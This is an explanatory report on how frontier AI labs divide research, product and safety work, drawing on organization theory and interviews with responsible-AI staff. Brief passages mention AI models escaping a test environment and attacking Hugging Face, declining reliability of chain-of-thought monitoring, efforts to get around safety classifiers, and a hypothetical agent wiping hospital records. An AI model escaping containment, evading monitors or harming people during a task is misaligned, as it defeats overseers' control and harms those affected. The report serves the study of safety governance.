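# Research, product and safety teams inside AI companies: structure, status and the priority given to safety

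## How AI companies divide research, product and safety work

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, split their staff into groups with different jobs. Research groups invent and train the models. Product groups turn them into things people pay for, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Safety groups look for ways the models could do harm and try to prevent it.

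AI companies divide research, product and safety work as they grow. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In a company that small, the same person can train a model and test it. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and reported around 5,300 in the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). At that size, people specialise and depend on colleagues they have never met.

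Critics often claim that safety teams have low status inside AI companies, and that the companies therefore sacrifice safety whenever it requires time or money. These are separate claims about status and outcomes, and judging either takes some knowledge of what each team does.

### From research idea to running product

A model starts as an idea for making training cheaper or the result more capable. Researchers try the idea on small models and, if it works, ask for more computing power ("compute") to try it on larger ones. This early work already matters to safety staff, because a change in how a model learns can make the finished model harder to supervise. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text, the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, write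 in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this monitoring became less reliable in the company's Astra-class models. Tomek Korbak worked on finding out why. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before it builds them into training.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The pre-training team needs long, uninterrupted use of data and chips. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Capability and safety work overlap here, since the same technique can teach a model to write software or to refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops methods, environments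 and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that also works on the assistant's persona. Such a team needs to get its own material into the training run before the run ends.

Then evaluators test what the model can do. They need an early copy of it, compute to run it on, and enough time before launch to act on a bad result. They also need security engineers, because a model can break out of its test environment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models did this and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

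If the tests suggest that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, safeguards engineers build classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has also built an automated system to do this, which it compared with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic said the system met the goal of at least matching the outsiders, but this was the company's own assessment. Safeguards staff need the cooperation of product staff because every filter adds some delay and false alarms annoy paying customers.

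For the launch, engineers who specialise in inference (running a finished model for users) make the model fast and cheap enough to sell, and product managers plan the release. Someone must also write the system card, the public document that sets out what the company knows about the model and its risks. Whoever writes it depends on nearly everybody, including evaluators for results, trainers for a description of what they did, and product managers for a schedule that leaves time to write. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* explains that Robinson helped to develop and share these documents at OpenAI. He left in the autumn of 2026 after producing the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises an essay in which he complained that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Each company's written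 rules determine who may hold back a launch.

After launch, monitoring staff watch for misuse and odd behaviour and report what they find to the people who build safeguards and train the next model. Companies also monitor their own use of models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

### Kinds of safety team

The same news page also has an announcement of new protections for teenagers, which gives some idea of how broad the term "safety" is. At least five kinds of work are called safety or are closely related to it.

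Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of their work concerns models that do not exist yet. In December 2023, OpenAI had one group, Superalignment, studying the safety of future superintelligent models and another, Safety Systems, dealing with misuse of current ones, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

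Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm or cause it directly. OpenAI calls this work preparedness. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does much of it and writes for outsiders as well as colleagues. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists decision-makers in national security, policy and industry among those for whom the team prepares evidence.

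Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and usage rules around a deployed product. Security staff protect the company's own systems, above all the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur.

Responsible AI is the older and broader label, common in large technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the subject, covers fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, accessibility, ethics and safety. Anthropic has a unit with some of the same concerns, the Anthropic Institute, where co-founder Jack Clark leads research on the economic and social effects of advanced AI, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo*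 (2026).

How close a team is to the product depends mostly on what prompts its work. A safeguards engineer may spend an afternoon responding to a new way around a filter, while an evaluator plans each month around launch dates. An alignment researcher can spend a year studying a failure that no customer has encountered.

Prestige is harder to document, and what follows is inference. Laboratories tend to admire people who can train models and publish about it, and alignment research uses the same skills. Korbak wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning for aligning language models, applied those techniques at Anthropic and then joined OpenAI, a career that resembles a capability researcher's. Safeguards and security staff do demanding engineering, but their best result is that no incident occurs. Responsible-AI staff often come from law, policy or the social sciences, and colleagues trained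 in machine learning may not know how to judge the kinds of evidence those fields use.

### What the groups compete for

All these groups draw on the same limited supplies:

- Compute. A cluster that spends a week testing one model cannot spend that week training the next one or serving customers.
- Headcount. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports. It had already moved dozens, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. A hundred people is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but the earlier transfers came largely out of the teams that build and run the models.
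- Pay. Rival labs bid for anyone who can train a large model, so a safety researcher with that skill can bargain in a way that a policy analyst usually cannot.
- Publication. A paper earns its authors a reputation outside the company. It may also hand a method to competitors, or tell customers about a flaw.
- Credit. Everyone can see a launch. Few people hear about the misuse that a filter stopped.
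- Access to executives, which depends partly on the reporting line, the chain of managers between a team and the top.
- A say in launches. When OpenAI put safety and research under one executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* carries the statement.

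### Status, power and priority

People arguing about the standing of safety teams tend to conflate status, power and priority. Status is the respect that colleagues give a person or group. Power is control over resources or decisions that others need. Priority concerns what prevails when safety work conflicts with speed, revenue or capability research.

Virtue AI, a security start-up, had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US standards agency NIST before Meta recruited its founders and staff in June 2026. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. The group left four months later. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Meta attributed the split to differences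 in working approach, so the case doesn't prove that safety concerns were overruled. It does show that a sought-after group whose leaders report to an executive may not keep its place in a company.

People can also hold power without being admired for it. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Whoever manages access to them controls something researchers need every day, whether or not the researchers respect the job. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body of outsiders, has a more formal power: it can appoint a majority of the company's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. This gives the trust great power over who governs the company, but it doesn't determine whether a test planned for next week gets the chips it needs.

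Finally, a company's leaders may give safety priority themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also announces that the company put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen safety and security. By his account, Anthropic put safety ahead of speed and accepted a delay of at least six weeks. The announcement does not establish that any safety team could have imposed the delay alone, and a chief executive could also refuse such a delay.

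### A shared job title

Job titles are a poor guide to rank. Some labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use "member of technical staff" for both researchers and engineers, a title long used at Bell Labs, an American telephone company's research arm. The shared title removes the old distinction between researchers who have the ideas and engineers who carry them out. An alignment researcher and a pre-training engineer can hold the same title, so neither appears junior to the other.

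Staff who share the title can still differ in pay, compute budget and how much influence their managers have. The company gives the title only to staff it counts as technical, which can exclude policy and legal specialists whose work is relevant to safety.

Outsiders can get even the more specific titles wrong. Mint calls Robinson the leader of OpenAI's Safety Systems team but, in the same article, lists Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems. Kommersant gives Robinson the higher title of head of OpenAI's safety department.

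### Where safety sits in late 2026

OpenAI was merging its research and safety functions in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Its safety teams come under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as head of safety. At Anthropic, chief science officer Jared Kaplan's responsibilities span technical research, model evaluation and reducing risks from advanced AI, according to Expansión. Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Meta says that its safety, alignment and frontier risk work continues inside Meta Superintelligence Labs.

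### What outsiders can see

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI told Constantin that it had not. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so they disagree partly about what counts as a team.

Confidentiality causes much of the difficulty. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) leaves out material covered by his confidentiality agreements and warns that a junior employee in a company of "many silos and secrets" knows little about the whole. Others may stay silent out of fear. OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. The three deny being the source of a leak to the press, and they write that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak.

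Outside assessors get more access, within limits. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their task requires. However, conversations are more useful than code for studying how groups treat one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. Terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees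 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. Organization theory predicts how departments gain standing, but it draws mostly on other industries. Academic studies gather evidence directly from practitioners, though 106 of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Former employees and reporters provide the most vivid accounts of the frontier labs, but these often come from people who are anonymous or have a grievance. Court filings include documents and sworn testimony as well as untested allegations, such as California's claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety. Counts of staff, papers and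 compute are harder to slant, provided that safety work is defined sensibly. The companies' written rules show who holds formal authority. Banking, spaceflight and social media have longer records of what happened when safety staff were independent and when they were not.

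## What organization theory predicts about departments and their standing

Organization theory is the study of how firms, universities and other bodies divide work among departments and coordinate it. Researchers did the classic studies of departments mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, in plastics firms, breweries and universities. They wanted to know why colleagues in different departments misunderstand each other, and why some departments get their way more often than others. A lab that splits research, product and safety work is likely to run into both problems.

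### Why departments grow apart

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared companies in the American chemical, food and packaging industries. They interviewed and surveyed managers in sales, production and research, and found that departments within a company differed in four ways: how formal their rules were, how people dealt with one another, how far ahead they looked and what goals they cared about. Production managers found out within hours whether a line was running properly and worked to tight rules and short deadlines, while research scientists might wait years for a result. Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences differentiation and thought them useful because each department had adapted to the part of the outside world it dealt with.

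Lawrence and Lorsch used "integration" to mean how well departments worked together. Integration is harder when departments differ a lot, yet the most successful plastics firms had very different departments and integrated them well. These firms assigned people to work between departments. The effective ones had an outlook between those of the departments they connected, and colleagues listened to them because they knew the subject. In packaging, where products changed slowly, the more successful firm had departments that were more alike, and its top managers settled disputes. Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that the best structure depends on a firm's surroundings. They studied only ten companies, two of which made packaging, so the contrast between industries is suggestive at most.

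If they were right, it isn't a fault in a lab that its alignment researchers think in years and its product managers in weeks. Making the two groups more alike would reduce friction, but the lab could lose the long view. Putting departments under one executive, as OpenAI did with research and safety, may not be enough to coordinate them. The successful plastics firms relied on people whose job was to work between departments, and AI changes faster than plastics did.

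In *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, Dougherty (1992) found that departments in large firms understood new products through separate "thought worlds", each with its own knowledge and its own idea of what mattered. Technical staff tended to think of the market as a list of things the product should do, salespeople thought of particular customers, and planners thought of a market segment with a size and a growth rate. All of them could agree that the customer came first and still make different plans. Company routines made the problem worse, and successful innovators had overcome both the routines and the thought worlds. The study relied on interviews, and people may remember cooperation more favorably when a product has done well.

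The word "safe" could easily cause the same trouble in a lab. People could leave a launch meeting believing that they had agreed, though each meant something different by the word. An evaluator may take it to mean that a model can't help somebody make a weapon, while a safeguards engineer may think of how many bad requests get past the filter and a product manager may think of complaints.

Departments that understand each other can still fail to work together if one lacks the power to act. Dougherty and Hardy (1996), in *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations*, examined 15 firms that averaged 96 years in age and 54,000 employees. Innovators there failed to connect their new products with the firm's resources, processes and strategy, and lacked the power to do so. *The Illegitimacy of Successful Product Innovation in Established Firms* draws on 134 innovators. The successful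 ones met just as many signs as the unsuccessful ones that colleagues thought their work improper, but they more often recast the work as something the firm already valued.

Safety staff can do this too, for instance by presenting a test as a way to keep a large customer, but the tactic doesn't work for risks that no customer cares about. Frontier labs are much younger and smaller than these firms, and their routines may be easier to change.

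### How a department gains power

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, complained that researchers were so interested in power between individuals that they overlooked power between departments. *Power within organizations* (2012) discusses his study of industrial firms, which compared departments such as sales, production and research. In most of the firms, managers rated sales the most powerful.

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, offered an explanation for such differences. They argued that power comes from the division of labour. Once an organization has split up its work, every department depends on others, and a department is powerful when the others depend on it more than it depends on them. A contingency, in their vocabulary, is something that one department needs for its own work and that another department affects.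 Hickson and colleagues named three conditions that give a department control over such contingencies:

- It copes with uncertainty. Uncertainty means a lack of information about future events, so that other people can't plan. A department can cope by preventing the trouble, by forecasting it, or by dealing with it so well that nobody else notices. Merely facing a lot of uncertainty brings no power.
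- It is hard to replace. If a contractor or another department could do the same work, colleagues have less reason to give way.
- It is central to the workflow. This has two parts: how many other departments its work connects to, and how quickly and severely the organization's output would suffer if it stopped.

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described state tobacco factories in France where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and production stopped until they did. This gave them more power than their formal position suggested, and they protected it by keeping their knowledge to themselves.

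Alignment researchers are in almost the opposite position. Their work may affect every model a company sells, but the products would keep running if they all stopped working tomorrow. If the inference engineers stopped, customers would notice within hours. Safeguards staff are somewhere in between, because a filter keeps working until attackers find a way around it.

Astley and Zajac (1990) argued in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* that a department's power comes from its position in the workflow of the whole organization, and their findings supported this. Their argument corrected a common reading of the theory, in which departments trade favours in pairs and the one that needs less has more power. An evaluation team could owe favours to both research and product and still be powerful if every release had to pass through it.

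### Tests in manufacturing and universities

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974) tested their own theory in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power*, using questionnaires and interviews to compare departments within manufacturing companies, most of them breweries. Coping with uncertainty had the strongest relation to power, followed by how quickly a stoppage in the department's work would hurt output, then how hard the department was to replace, and then how many connections it had to other departments. The most powerful departments scored high on several of these. The results support the theory, but part of the evidence on power was managers' opinions of who had it, which may partly reflect how much they respected each department.

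In 1974, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois to see whether power also brings money. They measured power by asking department heads to rate each department's power and by counting its seats on important committees. More powerful departments got a larger share of the university's budget, even after Pfeffer and Salancik allowed for teaching load, national reputation and number of staff. The budgets of powerful departments also depended less on how many students wanted their courses.

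In a second paper from the same year, they looked for the sources of this power. A department's power correlated most strongly with its ability to bring in outside grants and contracts. National prestige and the relative size of the department's graduate programme correlated almost as strongly. Grants mattered to the whole university because part of the money went to the central administration as overhead.

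At Illinois, a department's teaching load did less for its budget than the department's power did. Teaching load is roughly comparable to the extra work evaluators take on when a company launches more models. An evaluation team that doubles the number of models it tests should therefore not count on getting twice the compute. It would be better placed if it brought in something the rest of the company needed, such as a government's permission to sell or the trust of a bank that wants to use the model.

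The study covers a single university, and its figures can't show whether grants or power came first. A department with a bigger budget can hire people who win grants, so grants at Illinois may have been partly a result of power as well as a source of it.

Later support has been weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified version. In her version, how strongly coping, centrality and being hard to replace lead to power depends on whether the department controls something strategically important. Her results partly supported the modified theory.

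Even if the theory is right about how power arises, power may be slow to shift. Salancik and Pfeffer argue in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that power struggles can be healthy, because they tend to bring forward the people who can deal with an organization's real problems. Formal authority, regulations and central control work against this by shielding those already in charge. A research group that gained its position when the main problem was building a model that worked at all may keep it after the main problem has changed. A safety team with a formal veto could likewise keep it long after its tests had stopped being any good.

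### Respect and quarrels over rank

Strategic-contingencies theory has little to do with respect, which researchers care about a great deal. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, reviewed research on how power and status reinforce each other. They mainly discuss individuals but designed their framework to apply to departments too.

Status can turn into power in two ways. People trust a respected colleague with resources, such as a budget, and whatever that colleague already controls becomes more desirable because of who controls it. Power turns into status only if others respect a person for having it. A difference in status or power therefore tends to grow. A lab's pre-training team might receive more compute because colleagues admire it, use it to produce a better model, and be admired more as a result.

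Magee and Galinsky point out that achievements nobody notices add nothing to status, because status exists only in the eyes of others. This puts safeguards staff at a disadvantage. A team that publishes its near misses inside the company might gain more respect than one that prevents twice as many incidents without telling anyone.

The qualities people respect also vary with the work. Magee and Galinsky cite research in which conscientious people ranked higher in an engineering firm and outgoing people ranked higher in a consulting firm. By analogy, the standing of safety staff should depend on whether a lab's employees think of themselves mainly as inventors or as people handling something dangerous, which is much harder to observe than a budget.

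Power and status don't always go together. Magee and Galinsky expect people with status but little power to struggle in negotiations, where resources count for more than esteem. Those with power but little status may strike others as undeserving. In *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide*, Anicich, Fast and colleagues (2016) argue that power without status drives conflict, because low status produces bad feelings and power makes people readier to act on them. If so, giving a poorly regarded safety team a veto to protect it could cause conflict, though the veto might still be worthwhile.

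Quarrels about rank can also damage the work. In *Status Conflict in Groups*, Bendersky and Hays (2012) define status conflict as a dispute over people's relative positions in their group's social hierarchy. They first followed five teams of full-time business students for ten weeks, using recordings of every meeting and copies of the teams' emails. Of 259 episodes of conflict, 47 per cent involved status, but only 10 per cent were about status alone. The other status conflicts were mixed with another disagreement, usually about the task. In one exchange, a student repeatedly refused a teammate's request for information, which Bendersky and Hays took as an apparent display of dominance.

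Bendersky and Hays then surveyed 240 working managers who studied part-time in 44 groups, and compared their answers with the grade for each group's final project. The groups handed in the project before the survey and got their grades afterwards, so the grades can't have affected the answers. The simple correlation between status conflict and grades was close to zero (−0.08). A negative relation appeared only after they controlled for other kinds of conflict, test scores, ethnic composition and the quality of cooperation. With those controls, groups with one standard deviation more status conflict did about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse. Reduced sharing of information seemed to explain part of this, though the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

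In the model's estimates, groups that argued a lot about the task but little about rank did best, at 1.75 standard deviations above average, while groups that argued a lot about both did worst, at 0.81 below.

The numbers are less reliable than they look, because that last model has ten predictors and only 44 groups. Status conflict was also closely correlated with personal friction (0.72), so the two are hard to separate. Bendersky and Hays were cautious about generalizing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who's in Charge* describes their more positive 2016 follow-up, which found that a fight over status can help team members agree on a hierarchy when they see it differently.

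Still, the mechanism is plausible for a lab. An evaluator who tells a research lead that the new model is dangerous starts an argument about the task. If the research lead hears a claim that evaluators rank above researchers, the argument becomes one about status, and the lead may send the next training log late or not at all. The studies were of students within small groups, so applying the finding to relations between departments is an extrapolation.

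### A hypothetical accident

The following example and its ratings are hypothetical. A lab sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. Its main uncertainty is whether its next model will be better than its rivals'. Then the agent wipes a hospital's patient records, and customers and a regulator want to know whether this could happen again. The lab's safety team, which handles both evaluations and safeguards, traces the failure to a flaw in training and builds a monitor that catches repeats. The chief executive orders that the team must test every new version before it is released.

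The table rates each team from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the three conditions, before and after the accident.

| Team | Copes with uncertainty | Hard to replace | Central to the workflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 14 → 13 |
| Product | 4 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 9 |
| Safety | 2 → 5 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 7 → 13 |

The safety team's standing rises to match research's. The accident created an uncertainty that mattered to everyone, and the safety team could deal with it. Only that team understood the monitor, and releases now had to wait for its tests. Research and product lose a little standing because beating rivals matters less while customers are holding back.

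Suppose instead that the lab hires an outside firm to run the monitor and lets releases go ahead while tests continue. The safety team still found the flaw, so its first rating still rises to 5. But it is now easy to replace (2) and no more central than before (2), so its total is 9, the same as product's. If the safety team had not found the flaw, the lawyers and public-relations staff who calmed the regulator might have gained the most.

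The theory has no formula for combining the ratings, so adding them is a choice made for the example. Multiplying them would make one low rating reduce a department's score much more. Safety would go from 12 to 80 in the first version of the story but only to 20 in the second, below product's 24. In the brewery results, the most powerful departments did well on several conditions, which fits multiplication somewhat better than addition but doesn't prove it.

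### Reasons for doubt

The age of these studies is a weakness, though perhaps less of one than it seems, because people still depend on colleagues who can do what they can't. But some of those colleagues can now leave more easily. Senior AI researchers have quickly started rival companies with roughly a billion dollars from investors, which a brewery's engineers could not have threatened to do. Because the researchers' power comes partly from outside the company, a theory about the workflow inside it will tend to underestimate that power.

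The difference in industry matters more. Brewers can tell when beer has gone wrong, but nobody in an AI lab can be sure that a safety team is coping with the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a long quiet period could result from good safety work or good luck. Coping with uncertainty was the strongest source of power in the manufacturing study, and it is the hardest thing for some safety teams to demonstrate. Evaluators and safeguards engineers can at least show test results and blocked attacks, while researchers who study future superintelligent models have much less evidence to show.

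Most of the evidence is also correlational. Powerful departments can take over the important tasks and give the dull ones away, so power may produce centrality rather than result from it. To tell which causes which, researchers would need to follow departments before and after a change that the departments didn't cause. Public accidents come fairly close to such a change, and studies of risk departments in banks partly fit this design.

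Another objection is that this approach leaves out the people in charge. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, takes up John Child's complaint that theories of this type neglect how power is actually exercised in organizations, and argues that it applies to the strategic-contingencies version. Somebody has to decide which uncertainties are important, and a chief executive can decide differently from the customers. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, describe a long-running debate over whether an organization's surroundings or its managers' choices determine what it does. They thought a satisfactory resolution unlikely because the rival schools use such different vocabularies that they don't address each other directly.

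This last objection seems the most serious for AI companies. The labs are young, their founders often still run them, and some founders started them because of their beliefs about the risks. Dario Amodei's decision to delay a training run at Anthropic doesn't seem to have happened because a department had made itself indispensable. But leaders' beliefs and departmental power are not entirely separate causes. A chief executive who worries about safety still needs someone to tell them which model is dangerous, and whoever supplies that information is coping with an uncertainty.

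### Predictions to check

Taken together, the theories predict several things about frontier labs that could turn out to be false.

1. After a public accident, a safety team should gain staff, compute and access to executives if it can explain the failure and prevent a repeat, and if outsiders can't easily do the same. A team that can't explain the failure should gain little. The gains should shrink once customers and regulators stop asking, unless the company has written them into its rules. If safety teams gain equally after every accident, whether or not they were any help, the theory is wrong about why they gain. What labs did after the incidents of 2026 is one test.

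2. Safety staff whose work a launch has to wait for should have more say over launches than safety staff whose work colleagues admire more. Dangerous-capability evaluators should therefore win more arguments about release dates than alignment researchers do, even where alignment researchers are better paid and better known. The prediction fails if prestige turns out to decide such arguments.

3. A veto should cause more conflict in the hands of a team that colleagues don't respect. One would expect more appeals over the team's head, and more results and model versions that reach it late. Labs that give the same formal power to well-regarded researchers should see less of this.

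4. When a reorganization leaves it unclear who ranks above whom, research and safety staff should share less information for a while, and share more again once people agree on the new order. If sharing improves at once, common management matters more than the research on status conflict would suggest.

5. If leaders' beliefs matter more than structure, the standing of safety should change when the chief executive changes, or changes his or her mind, even though the workflow stays the same. Two labs with similar products, similar accidents and similar organization charts should then treat their safety teams quite differently. If they treat them much alike, that would favour structure.

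## Interviews with people who do responsible-AI and safety work

Researchers have interviewed people in AI companies who ask product teams to change their plans. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 90 minutes and cover everyday work that theories drawn from breweries and universities can't describe. Most of the participants worked on responsible AI, and fewer worked on catastrophic risk. The researchers do not name the companies, because many participants would have talked less freely if the companies were named.

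### Reviews that product teams can decline

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All 30 studied, managed or assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. Participants from four companies described formal ethics review teams or programmes. Product teams used these reviews unevenly where they were opt-in.

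When ethics review is optional, reviewers first have to find people willing to work with them. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer held interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so the team had to look for products to work on. Others made friends in product teams, gave talks on fairness measures or ran workshops about well-known ethics failures. The people who agreed to work with them often had a personal interest in the subject and some spare time.

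All this took time away from measuring and fixing harms. It probably also skewed which products got a review, since teams that are in a hurry or don't care about ethics are more likely to decline one, and may be more likely to release a product with problems.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes even looser arrangements in late 2019. It draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations, in jobs ranging from engineering and law to sales. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several thought colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. Others depended on trusted contacts elsewhere in the company to pass information along. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model that was about to go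 into use. Some volunteers put their own careers at risk by doing this work.

People whose influence depends on personal contacts lose it when those contacts move. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues that identifies reorganizations as one of three main obstacles to ethics work, because they break up important relationships and teams lose what they have learned. The other two are launch pressure and the difficulty of quantifying ethics in companies that manage by numbers.

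### Work that does not count towards anyone's targets

The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that companies generally reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launches. Either group can see a risk assessment as a delay. One research scientist explained that a product team may like a proposed safeguard but still reject it because it doesn't improve the measures the company uses to judge the team or its members.

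People who propose safeguards usually have no figure to set against product metrics. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had no metric that captured the effect of their work. The most common measure was whether it brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, and volunteers had trouble fitting theirs into their performance reviews at all. A participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study compared this with an ordinary product proposal, where someone can promise to add 20 per cent to the main target by the end of the third quarter.

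Even if a product team makes the change, nobody can easily show which harms it prevented, so the ethics team still struggles to defend its funding.

Better measurement offers limited help. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. At one company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics staff got a fairness measure into the system for A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. Engineers could see the fairness measure next to the business figures but were free to ignore it.

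### Arriving late, with the wrong version

An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining the work on a major launch to help reduce its harms. The scientist was told, in essence, that release was three months away and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but they had not been enough to bring the scientist in early.

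People in China who do red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately attacking it, similarly told Ren and colleagues that this work often began once the product existed and was close to release. Some also worked under narrow instructions. One team at a social media company checked automatically generated comments against a list of assigned keywords, and its discussions did not go beyond the list. The 17 participants included five university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so the group is a poor guide to the largest labs.

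When testing happens late, teams have fewer ways to fix a bad result. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product goals typically cover two weeks to three months, while an ethicist told Rismani and colleagues that some recommendations could take months or even years to carry out in full. Close to a launch, a team has no time to collect new training data and may only have time to add a filter or a list of banned words.

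One company introduced such a list across all its systems before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. The applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose a quick fix like this nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff were not involved. Another participant had adapted by focusing on measures that a team could apply at the very end. This is sensible for the current product, but it gives the company no reason to start earlier next time.

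Research can be too slow to influence a product. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers at 12 companies between June and August 2023. One had studied the limitations of models that write image descriptions. By the time that researcher's paper came out, the product team had built the models into new features to meet its quarterly goal.

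Staff who arrive in time may still lack a suitable version of the product to test. The applied scientist's team had no access to an interface that behaved like the one customers would use, and could audit the product properly only by writing scripts to scrape its output. Obstacles can arise even when nobody resists the work. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues about models with incomplete documentation whose original developers had left, so nobody understood the whole system.

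Teams in the same company sometimes withhold information from each other. An accessibility researcher said that, because of non-disclosure agreements between teams, they didn't know whether a product would ever use their work. A product manager on an ethics team said that product teams sometimes kept release dates quiet. Getting a model late, or getting an unrepresentative copy, would be a bigger problem for a dangerous-capability evaluator than for a fairness team. The fairness team can keep measuring after release, but by then someone may already have used the dangerous capability.

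### Each group expects the other to check

Some gaps have causes other than low standing. Many researchers interviewed for the 2024 paper *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* believed their work affected society only once it went into a product, so they left it to product teams to think about the harm. They also said they knew little about how product teams would use their research and had no control over it. One thought it unfair to expect researchers to reduce harms caused by product staff misusing their work.

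A product manager in Rismani and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether the research team or the product managers who used the data should check that the datasets for attacking a product were representative. If each group expects the other to do it, the check may not happen, even though no one was overruled.

Some researchers trusted others to catch problems. A computational biologist told Deng and colleagues that worrying about biological weapons was somewhat unnecessary, because building one takes a lot of resources and the government would notice. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on its security engineers and lawyers. When they later worked through a draft questionnaire on the effects of their research, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse the research.

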